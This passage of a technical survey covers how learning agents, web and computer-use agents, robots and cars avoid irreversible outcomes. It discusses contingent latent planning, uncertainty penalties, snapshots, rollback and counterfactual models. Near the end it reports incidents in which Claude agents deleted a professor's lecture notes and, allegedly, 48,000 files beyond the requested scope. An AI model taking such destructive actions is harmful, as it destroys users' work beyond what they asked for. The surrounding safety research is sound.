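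The model also leaves out some ways of entering a trap, because it compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations. It therefore doesn't count the harm if the agent's own actions lead it into worse ones. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent could get close to the maximum reward, while needing less and less help, in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets.

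All these methods depend on the mentor's ability to avoid traps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for a task, it may be better not to use such an agent. If nobody knows what is behind the building's doors, the robot learns no more by asking for help than by running another simulated trial.

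## How can a planner be made to avoid outcomes it cannot reverse?

A robot's planner can repeat an action that caused an irreversible accident in its training data if the model doesn't predict the accident or the scoring rule doesn't penalize it enough. The planner can only guard against dangers missing from the data by being cautious about anything unfamiliar.

### Dangers that the model averages away

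*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, which Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues published in November 2026, deals with accidents that are in the data. In its main example, an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of some ice. The direct route takes 10 steps, but halfway across, the agent has a 50% chance of falling through. It is then stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The average time for crossing is

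0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps

A detour around the ice always takes 20 steps, so the agent should go around.

LeWorldModel's published planner chooses to cross the ice. The model learns by minimizing its squared prediction error, which is lowest when it predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If falling is 0, crossing is 1, and both are equally likely, predicting 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. The planner therefore compares plans using a predicted future that never happens and shows no fall. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize a fallen agent in the embeddings. Even when the agent really fell, the classifier typically labeled LeWorldModel's prediction as not fallen.

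They also prove that more search cannot solve this. Suppose a second patch of ice never breaks, and the embedding after stepping onto it is exactly the average of the embeddings for crossing and falling on the thin ice. A model that predicts only averages makes the same predictions for both patches, so a planner that relies on it has to treat them alike. Crossing loses an average of 10 steps on the thin ice compared with the detour, while taking the detour loses 10 steps on the solid ice.

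### Contingent Latent Planning

Their planner, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), leaves the world model unchanged and makes three changes to how the planner scores a plan.

CoLaP simulates eight possible futures for each plan. A small additional network, the sampler, adds a random offset to each prediction, and training minimizes

average distance from a sample to the real outcome − ½ × average distance between two samples

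If the outcomes are 0 and 1, a sampler that always returns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that returns 0 and 1 equally often scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Lower scores are better, so training favors samples that are each either a fall or a crossing, rather than a blend of the two. The sampler learns from 5,000 recordings that the world model has not trained on, because a world model can memorize what happened in its own training data, which would make random outcomes look predictable.

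CoLaP also replaces the distance to the goal with an estimate of the time needed to reach it. An agent that has fallen through the ice may be close to the goal, but it will never get there. The estimate has to be asymmetric, because the agent can fall in with one step but cannot get back out.

A symmetric measure cannot register a trap. Suppose d is the estimated time between two situations, and d is the same in both directions. If going from the ice to the water takes one step, then d(water, ice) is also at most 1. The route from the water to the goal via the ice then gives

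d(water, goal) ≤ d(water, ice) + d(ice, goal) ≤ 1 + d(ice, goal)

If the agent is five steps from the goal when it falls, the estimate can rise to six at most, even though the true time is unlimited.

CoLaP learns its asymmetric time estimate without labeled accidents. Training pushes up the estimated time between randomly chosen images, but keeps it at about one step or less when one image follows the other in a recording. The recordings include falls into the water, so the estimated time to fall in stays short. They include no escapes, so training can push the estimated time to get out up to its cap of 50 steps.

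This estimate has two weaknesses. If the recordings never show a return that is possible, the method will treat a harmless situation as a trap. The estimate also reflects the shortest recorded route, even if that route succeeded by luck. CoLaP samples futures for only five steps in most tasks, and beyond that point the estimate assumes that risky steps succeed.

The last change lets a plan depend on what the agent observes. Suppose two doors lead to the goal in 10 steps each, and one, chosen at random, won't open. Trying the wrong door first adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. A switch shows which door works, and visiting it first takes 12 steps in total. A planner that chooses one fixed sequence of actions cannot use this information, so it counts the visit as two wasted steps.

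CoLaP searches for pairs of plans that share their first one or two steps. It then groups the sampled futures by what the agent would observe at that point, because the agent could not tell apart futures that look alike. Each group continues with the plan that suits it better. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this branching helps only if a useful observation comes before the irreversible outcome. In their tests with an exact simulator, CoLaP raised success on the two-door task from 59% to 87%. The agent visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes with branching and in none without it.

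### How well it worked

Across nine simulated tasks, seven of them with irreversible accidents, Chowdhury and colleagues report an average success rate of 66.8% for CoLaP and 45.4% for LeWorldModel's published planner. They measured each change separately on four tasks that the planner could almost always solve when the hazard was switched off:

| Planner | Average success on the four tasks |
|---|---|
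| One predicted future, distance to the goal | 55.4% |
| Sampled futures, distance to the goal | 61.9% |
| One predicted future, time to the goal | 67.9% |
| Sampled futures, time to the goal | 88.9% |
| Sampled futures, time to the goal, branching | 91.4% |

Sampling futures and scoring them by time work much better together than separately. To avoid a fall reliably, the planner needs a model that predicts it and a score that penalizes it more than a near miss. Sampled futures reached only 61.1% with a symmetric time estimate. Branching added little because the falls in these tasks come without warning.

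Chowdhury and colleagues also gave a planner with one predicted future 20 to 22 times as many samples, so that it took as long to plan as CoLaP. Its average success rate on four tasks rose only from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP reached 81.4%.

CoLaP did poorly when it had to move objects. It succeeded in 13.5% of attempts to push a block past a pit, compared with 37.5% for the published planner, which pushes the block straight across. The safe route first takes the pusher away from the position shown in the goal picture, and CoLaP rarely completes it because it looks only five steps ahead. CoLaP succeeded in 0.5% of attempts to carry a cube past a hole with a robot arm. The arm fills most of the image, so the embedding hardly changes when the cube moves. Planning with one predicted future did badly on both tasks even without the hazard.

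All these results depend on recordings of the accidents. In one task, a robot arm breaks if it touches a certain patch, and it broke in 21.6% of the 15,000 recordings, or about 3,200 times. The researchers also used the simulator's record of positions to find moments near the hazard, and made these half of the sampler's training data. CoLaP tolerates some change in a known danger. In a similar task, raising the chance of breaking from 50% to 75% per crossing, without retraining, lowered success only from 92% to 87.5%. But CoLaP has no way to learn about an accident that never appears in the data.

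### Learning which actions can be undone

An agent can also estimate directly whether an action is reversible. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced a way to estimate this from the order of events. If recordings show a glass both intact and in pieces, the intact glass always comes first, which suggests that breaking it is irreversible. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so closing a door is probably reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a reversibility classifier of this kind to detect when a robot needed human help.

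Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, criticize the 2021 method because it depends on how the agent happens to behave. If the agent rarely goes back, the method may label a reversible action as irreversible. They instead keep a separate estimate Φ for each action in each state. After the action, the agent waits up to K steps to see whether it returns to the state it left. It sets y to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, then updates

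Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

where α is a small learning rate. The agent then learns from a reduced reward, r − λ(1 − Φ). If λ is 2, an action from which the agent returns 90% of the time loses 0.2, and one from which it never returns loses 2. This estimate still depends on the agent's behavior, because an agent that walks straight to its goal has no reason to go back. It also penalizes harmless irreversible steps, such as breaking the seal on a box of supplies.

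In a small grid world with a cliff, the full method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. But the method includes a "rollback" that returns the agent to its previous state after a bad step, and Sorstkins and colleagues found that this was the critical component. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that cannot undo real actions. The agent also has to take an action to learn whether it can return, which is too late if the action leads into a trap.

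### Penalizing what the model does not know

If an accident is missing from the data, a planner can use pessimism, scoring a plan lower where the model is uncertain or has little data. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does this in theory. The best-known practical methods date from 2020 and come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies in a learned model with the reward

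r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the value of any policy in the penalized model is no higher than its true value. A policy that looks good after the penalty is then at least that good in the environment.

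The λ needed for this guarantee can be very large. It is 99 when the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1. A 1% error in the next-state probabilities then reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, which is almost the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues instead tuned λ.

The true error is also unknown, so Yu and colleagues estimated it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Each network predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the widest of these ranges. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also mixes uncertainty about the model with randomness in the environment, because a network may correctly predict a wide range when the environment is random. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty about the model.

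Suppose the robot's model scores throwing the glass at 1.2 and carrying it at 1, with uncertainties u of 0.4 and 0.02. If λ is 1, subtracting the penalty λu leaves scores of 0.8 and 0.98, so the robot carries the glass. If λ is 0.25, the scores are 1.1 and 0.995, so it throws the glass. The penalty prevents this mistake only if u is high enough for the throw and someone has set λ high enough.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied the same kind of penalty to real robots.

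### Treating unfamiliar actions as traps

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It trains four networks to predict the next state and measures the largest disagreement between any two of them. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, it marks that combination of state and action as unknown. In the model, an unknown combination leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Known combinations keep their predicted results.

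HALT is a trap that exists only in the model. It works like an environment used in Cohen and Hutter's proof, where reward is zero forever after an unprecedented event. The agent avoids unfamiliar actions because the model predicts permanent punishment for them, regardless of their real effects.

Kidambi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. Without HALT, the policies improved at first, but on three of the robots they often got worse after a few hundred rounds of training because they exploited the model's errors. With HALT, the policies improved almost steadily, and the value predicted by the model never rose far above the value in the real environment.

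Yu and colleagues argue that their milder penalty has the advantage of letting the agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. This is useful when mistakes are reversible. Near a trap, a single uncertain step may be irreversible, so MOReL's rule is safer if its detector works.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a variant that ends a simulated trial when it leaves the region covered by the data. The final state has a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward. This discourages the agent from leaving only if it could otherwise expect a positive reward.

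### Keeping simulated trials short

An older way to limit model errors is to keep every simulated trial close to a real situation. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which repeats these steps:

1. Act in the real environment, record what happens, and train an ensemble of models on the records.
2. Pick a recorded state at random.
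3. Simulate k steps from there with the current policy, choosing one of the models at random for each step.
4. Improve the policy using the simulated steps.

Each trial starts from a recorded state, so many short trials can together cover a long task without errors building up over its whole length.

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far a policy's true value can fall below the estimate. With a little algebra, it becomes

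2R × [γ^k × ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k × ε_m / (1 − γ)]

where R is the largest reward, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. Longer trials reduce the cost of relying on old behavior but add more model error. With γ = 0.99, the best k is 0 whenever ε_m is at least as large as ε_π, which means not using the model at all. If ε_m is half of ε_π, the best k is about 70.

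*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) first derived a bound that made such a cautious assumption about the model error ε_m that the best number of steps to simulate, k, was always 0. It then measured how the error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more data. This justified using the model for short simulated trials. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later adjusted the length of each trial to the model's uncertainty.

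Short trials do not specifically protect against traps, because they can miss effects that appear late. MBPO also corrects its model by continuing to act in the real environment, so an agent may discover a trap by entering it.

### Checking whether a predicted state looks familiar

A planner can also check its predictions with a separate detector. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned from the same images as the world model, so it should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner, which extends DINO-WM, chooses the plan with the lowest

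distance to the goal + w × total reconstruction error along the way

They tested it on simulated tasks with small training sets, measuring how far the objects ended up from their goal positions. The lower the number, the better:

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing small particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Pushing a rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
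| Moving a cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The detector helped most with the cloth and very little with the particles. The best weight differed between tasks. Each result is an average over only five scenes. Jing and Boularias suggest that a high weight makes the planner neglect the goal, and they acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states.

The detector checks whether a predicted state looks familiar, but a familiar prediction can still be wrong. If the robot's model predicts that a thrown glass will land upright on the table, the predicted scene looks like many in the training data, so the autoencoder will reconstruct it well and the throw will receive almost no penalty.

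### Do uncertainty estimates catch the errors that matter?

All these forms of pessimism need a signal that is high where the model is wrong, and recent evidence on such signals is mixed. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which uncertainty and prediction error typically rise together outside the training data, but argues that penalizing each step separately ignores how uncertainty about the environment affects long-term reward.

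*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) measured how well uncertainty ranked predictions by accuracy. The score was below 0.6 in 5 of 18 tests, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper's method drops the uncertainty penalty and uses uncertainty only to decide when to stop a simulated trial. The exact ranking then matters less, as long as uncertainty exceeds the stopping threshold when a prediction is severely wrong.

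Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a more serious problem in the type of model that the Dreamer agents use. They trained models on four simulated control tasks and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. They then ran 50-step trials inside the models from familiar and unfamiliar states, carried out the same actions in the simulator, and compared the results.

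In trials from unfamiliar states, uncertainty started high but soon fell to the level seen in trials from familiar states, while the real error accumulated. The predictions appeared to drift back towards situations that were common in the training data. The networks made similar predictions for those situations, but the agent would not really have been in them. In a model that used joint positions instead of images, a trial from an unfamiliar state became unstable and uncertainty stayed high, so a penalty would have worked as intended.

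The Dreamer-type models also overestimated rewards, probably because their training data contained mostly successful behavior in the situations they drifted towards. A planner could therefore simulate an accident followed by an impossible recovery. An uncertainty penalty would apply to the first few steps but miss most of the error. Berger and colleagues say their evidence for the drift itself is qualitative. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve the problem, because it comes from how these models represent the world.

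The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty from unsupported confidence. A model may be right to be uncertain about a random event. It fails when its confidence does not match how often it is wrong, and this mismatch is most likely where data are scarce.

An ensemble can miss rare accidents even in familiar situations. Suppose the robot has performed an action 100 times, with a 1% risk of permanent damage each time. There is a 37% chance that none of the recordings contains an accident. In that case, all the networks would predict that the action is safe, and neither MOPO nor MOReL would penalize it.

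An agent that learns only from recorded data cannot correct errors in its world model. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared agents that collected their own data with agents that trained in a world model built from existing data. The agents without new data did worse across many tasks. According to the study, this is because they reach unfamiliar states where the model is wrong and never get the feedback that would correct it.

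### What caution gives up

An uncertainty penalty applies to every unfamiliar action, including good ones. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy MOPO finds satisfies

true value of the chosen policy ≥ true value of π − 2λ × total uncertainty of π

for every policy π, as long as u is a valid limit on the error. Suppose carrying the glass is worth 1 and its total penalty, λ times its uncertainty, is 0.02. A new technique is worth 1.5 but has a total penalty of 0.6. The guarantee is 0.96 based on carrying and only 0.3 based on the new technique. It promises that the robot will do nearly as well as carrying the glass, but not that it will find the better technique.

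Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the recordings omit even a small part of what the best policy does, no method that learns only from them can fully avoid this loss of reward in the worst case. In their experiments, MOReL did much worse with recordings of random behavior than with recordings of a partly trained robot. On a two-legged walker, for example, it scored 1,290 with the random recordings and 3,709 with the others.

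Some of the loss comes from the particular method. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert behavior even when the data contain it. In the original MOPO results, plain imitation scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7 on recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, half of them from a fully trained policy. MOReL scored 108.7 on this task, so pessimism itself does not explain the failure.

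Moderate caution can help an agent find new behavior. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead, and used them to train policies to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recording scored 2,312 on the new task. A policy trained in the model without a penalty scored 14, while MOPO, which includes the penalty, scored 2,531. On a second task, where a running robot had to jump, the best recording scored 1,809, the policy without a penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. The new behavior was close enough to the data for the model to predict it, and the penalty kept the policy away from behavior further from the data, where the model made errors. The simulated robots could fall without lasting harm, so the researchers could try different settings and see which worked.

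If the environment contains a trap, nobody can tune the penalty weight λ by trying several values and counting the accidents. A low λ may let the agent enter the trap, and a high one confines it to what it has already seen, much as MuZero's policy prior favors familiar moves. The penalty depends only on the model's uncertainty, so it discourages undiscovered shortcuts as much as undiscovered traps. Telling them apart requires further information, for example from a mentor.

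A planner could in principle use a low λ where its actions are reversible and a high one elsewhere, but it would need to know which unfamiliar actions it can undo. Reversibility estimates come from records of agents returning, or failing to return, to earlier states, and no such records exist for an action that nobody has tried.

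## How do software agents, robots and cars test actions before taking them?

Developers can often save the whole state of a software agent's environment and restore it later, so the agent can try an action that nobody has tried before and still undo it. They can therefore provide reversible trials either by having the agent predict an action's result with a learned model or by letting it carry out the action in a copy that they can reset. The copy may be a duplicate folder, a test version of a website or a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software.

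| Action | With a learned model | With a copy or snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | The file stays untouched, but the prediction may be wrong | The agent sees the real result, and restoring the snapshot brings the file back |
| Sending a message | The model can guess the reply | The system can hold the message back, but then nobody replies. Nobody can reliably take back a message after sending it |
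| Making a payment | The model can predict the confirmation page | The agent can pay a dummy account. After a real payment, a refund returns the money but does not erase the transaction |
| Forcing a robot's joint | The model can predict a break without causing one | Nobody can restore a broken part, only replace it |

### Predicting the result of a click

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a language model as its world model. They point out that a single shopping site offers many actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as submitting an order, and that researchers cannot reset a real website. A language model has learned from many web pages, so it can often describe what a click will do before the agent makes it.

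WebDreamer repeats these steps:

1. A language model reads the task and a screenshot, proposes several actions and drops the ones that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. To look further ahead, it proposes a next action on the imagined page and describes that result too.
4. A language model scores each imagined future as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several such scores.
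5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average on the real site, then starts again from the new page.

In one example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" had the highest score, 0.8, which could be the average of three scores of 1 and two of 0.5.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that does not plan and with one that searches by acting on the site. To return to an earlier page, the searching agent resets the site and repeats the actions that led there. It can do this only on VisualWebArena, a test that runs on researchers' own copies of websites.

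| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web (real sites) | Mind2Web-Live (real sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Search with resets | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |

Search with resets solved slightly more tasks than WebDreamer but was much slower. On a classified ads site, it took 749 seconds per task, compared with 184 for WebDreamer and 68 for an agent that didn't plan.

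WebDreamer did best when it simulated only one step ahead. In longer simulations, the language model proposed actions that were unavailable on the page it had just predicted, so every plan began to look plausible.

These results used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Gu and colleagues also trained a much smaller world model, which did nearly as well on the real sites, with 35.0% and 24.0%. They trained it on 3.1 million usable interactions, recorded by a program that clicked and typed semi-randomly on live websites. As with MC-AIXI-CTW, the simulated trials depended on many real ones.

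### Searching by going back

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) improves search on the website itself, the alternative to planning in a learned world model. It separates a website's temporary state, such as open tabs and scroll position, from its persistent state, such as data on the server. An agent can always undo changes to the temporary state, but not always changes to the persistent state.

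WebOperator returns to an earlier page state by opening a second browser tab, loading the nearest saved web address and repeating only the steps that came after it, such as filling in a form. Before each step, it compares the page with its earlier record. If they differ, it stops and leaves the main tab unchanged.

WebOperator treats most button clicks, and the Enter key, as potentially destructive and puts them off in favor of safer actions. After taking one of these potentially destructive actions, it checks the browser's network traffic. A request that only fetches data suggests that nothing changed, while one that submits or deletes data suggests a permanent change. If the change seems permanent, WebOperator discards every earlier page from its search and restarts from the current page. In Demski's terms, it is a controller when it takes a destructive action and a selector the rest of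 the time.

WebOperator, also using GPT-4o, completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a related set of website copies. It went back at least once in about 40% of its successes. But on a subset of 155 tasks, adding an ordinary tree search to the agent lowered success from 54.8% to 51.6%. Only the full system, which chooses more carefully when to take risky actions and checks each return, reached 60.0%.

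The network check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that WebOperator had flagged in advance as destructive. The check also runs after the action, so it stops the agent from planning with outdated pages but cannot restore a deleted record.

### Predicted futures against real ones

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches most directly. In the study, a model proposed three actions on a desktop computer, then acted as a judge and picked one. In one condition, the judge was given text predictions of the results. In another, it was given real screenshots of the results, which the researchers obtained by saving a virtual machine, carrying out each action and restoring the machine. Some agents also had a tutorial for the task.

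These are the success rates on 360 tasks, with up to 50 steps per task and the model Qwen3-VL-32B:

| What the judge sees | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Predicted results, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Predicted results, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real results, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real results, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

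The researchers adapted WebDreamer's method to these tasks, and it scored 47.0% and 47.5% without a tutorial. Seeing two real steps ahead added about three percentage points without a tutorial and almost nothing with one.

Nguyen and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons for 2,116 failures among agents that saw real results. Most often, the agent misjudged whether it had completed the task. The next most common reason was the judge misreading the agent's progress, for example by repeating an action that had already failed. An agent with a resettable machine still needs a correct test of success. The researchers did not train their judges to use predictions, and a better judge might benefit more from them.

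Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, trained such an evaluator for phone apps. It learns from recorded examples which action to choose and does not need to predict the next screen. The table shows success rates on 116 Android tasks, with three models proposing the actions:

| Model proposing actions | Its own first choice | Choice using predicted screens | Choice by the trained evaluator |
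|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 46.6% |

Training the evaluator with predicted screens as an extra input changed its ranking score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, predictions did better with Qwen3-VL-8B on a set of small web tasks, at 38.9% against 32.0%.

Other results are also mixed. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that predicting the next screen in Microsoft Office improved an agent's decisions. *WebWorld* (2026) found limited gains from looking ahead and concluded that web models are more valuable for producing training data. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tend not to consult a world model even when it would help, and that more capable agents are less likely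 to consult one.

A screenshot may also omit information needed to predict what an action will do. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests how well models of phone screens handle hidden state, and lists several that predict the next screen from only the current screen and an action. Suppose two checkout pages look identical, but one will charge a saved card immediately. A model given only the page must make the same prediction for both. A full copy of the shop's system would include the saved card.

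Most of these experiments measure how many tasks an agent completes, so they provide little evidence about how often predictions prevent lasting damage. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studies prevention directly and reaches the conclusion in its title. It compares agents that receive no predictions, agents that may consult them, and agents whose actions a safety system restricts based on predicted consequences.

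### What a snapshot can restore

A snapshot can restore only the state it includes. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some coding agents undo actions by restoring files while programs keep running, so the data in a program's memory may no longer match the files. Repeating every earlier action from the start would fix this, but it takes longer as the search gets deeper. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine includes its memory, but saving or restoring one can take about 0.1 to 2 seconds.

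*Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to data on other computers. Suppose an agent installs the software it needs, takes a snapshot, and then creates a file and changes a remote database. Rolling back has to remove the file and undo the database change but keep the software. *Planarian* can also fork a snapshot into separate branches, so an agent can try several approaches without one affecting another.

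Neither method can undo an effect on someone outside the system. *Cordon* (2026) can therefore roll back local changes, but has to delay, audit or compensate for external effects such as messages and network requests. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to groups of actions that should succeed or fail together. It holds back irreversible actions until the whole group is ready. If the group fails, it drops the held actions and tries to reverse the others. This protection depends on classifying each action correctly.

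Delaying an action does not help if the agent needs the response. For example, an agent has to ask a supplier for a price before it can compare that price with other offers.

Rollback can cause damage if it restores the agent's records but not the outside world. For example, an agent that is rolled back to a point before it made a payment may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes such repeated effects as a known failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any form of rollback.

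### A professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox, an online storage service, kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

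The stored versions made the deletion reversible but did not prevent it. If the agent had worked on a separate copy, Baude could have noticed the missing files before replacing the originals.

A prediction could have prevented the deletion only if it had listed the files that would disappear and something had compared that list with the request. Predicting only what appears on the screen might not be enough, because a standard delete command usually prints nothing when it succeeds, whichever files it removes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict the exact output of typed commands, with instructions to track side effects as well.

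For a trial on a copy to be reversible, the copy must also have no path back to the original. In TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, a developer alleges that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. According to the article, the agent had been told to change only a test copy, but it misread where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another.

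### Robots and the exact retry

Robot developers cannot save and restore the state of a robot and its surroundings, so they rely more on models. In the *WoVR+* tests, simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.97. That is high enough for developers to compare whole policies with less wear on the robot, but it does not show that the model will correctly predict the result of a particular movement.

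*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies what a robot can learn from a single real outcome. Its main example is a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. After the boat arrives, the method estimates where another heading would have taken it in the same current:

estimate = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

Suppose a robot's model predicts that a firm push will move a glass 20 centimeters and a gentle push 15. The robot pushes firmly and the glass moves 23 centimeters, perhaps because the table slopes. The estimate for a gentle push is then 23 + 15 − 20 = 18 centimeters.

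The researchers tested this in five simulated environments, including a robot hand and an underwater vehicle. After one attempt, a planner had to find an action that would have reached a given goal. The researchers then replayed the same event in the simulator, with the same hidden disturbance, to see whether that action worked.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned model, ignoring the observed outcome | 9–25% |
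| Exact simulator, ignoring the observed outcome | 14–23% |
| Learned model, corrected by the observed outcome | 35–69% |
| The same, after two more attempts at the same event | 51–97% |

One real outcome was more useful than a perfect simulator that did not include that outcome. But the retries required an exact reset. When the simulated robots had to continue without a reset, the correction still raised success from 4–25% to 11–51% if a fault lasted the whole episode. If a new disturbance appeared at every step, success changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. A robot can therefore use one failure to correct for a lasting fault, such as a badly calibrated joint, but not for a brief disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

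The method also assumes that actions and disturbances act like separate forces and that their effects change smoothly. It can fail when a small difference determines whether two objects touch, as it does in many breakages. In Push-T, predictions of the block's speed were worse with the correction than when the outcome was ignored, even with exact average predictions from the simulator.

### Cars

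Developers of driverless cars, such as Waymo and Wayve, have built learned models that generate driving scenes. They can use these models to train and test driving software on situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage on a road. To check such a model, a developer can start it from a recorded moment, give it the steering and braking commands the car used, and compare its predictions with the rest of the recording.

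This checks only what the car did. Simulators are often used to find out what would have happened if the car had done something else, and *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no number of recordings can settle this alone. Suppose that when cars pass an obstacle on the left, the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 meter, and the same is true on the right. In any given event, the two gaps might always be equal, or they might always add up to 1 meter. Both possibilities produce the same recordings. But if a car passed on the left with a gap of 0.9 meters, the gap on the right would have been 0.9 meters in the first case and 0.1 meters in the second.

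Correcting the model with the observed outcome does not always help either. *Counterfactual World Models* gives braking on ice as a case that breaks its assumptions, because the ice changes the effect of the brakes instead of adding a separate force. Suppose that, on average, a car slows by 6 meters per second in one second of hard braking and by 1.5 in one second of gentle braking. On a patch of ice that makes both less effective, hard braking slows the car by only 4. The formula gives 4 + 1.5 − 6 = −0.5 for gentle braking, which would mean the car speeds up.

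### When to use a copy and when to use a model

A copy is better than a learned model when it contains everything the action can affect. The agent then sees the real result, including the effects of hidden data. The result is just as reliable for an action unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, an agent can reorganize a copy of a database, check that no records are missing and then repeat the change on the original. It still has to make sure that nobody has changed the original in the meantime.

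A system has to use a model to test an action in advance when the result depends on a customer's reply, another driver or a part that may break. A model can also be useful when copying the environment would take too long, provided a wrong prediction would do no lasting harm.

In many tasks, an agent can test some actions in a copy and use its model to predict the results of the others. Suppose an agent has to take 50 actions, 48 that affect only files and two that send messages, and its model is right about each action 99% of the time, independently. If the agent uses the model for all 50, the chance that every prediction is right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If it tests the 48 file actions in a copy and uses the model only for the two messages, the chance is 0.99^2, or about 98%.
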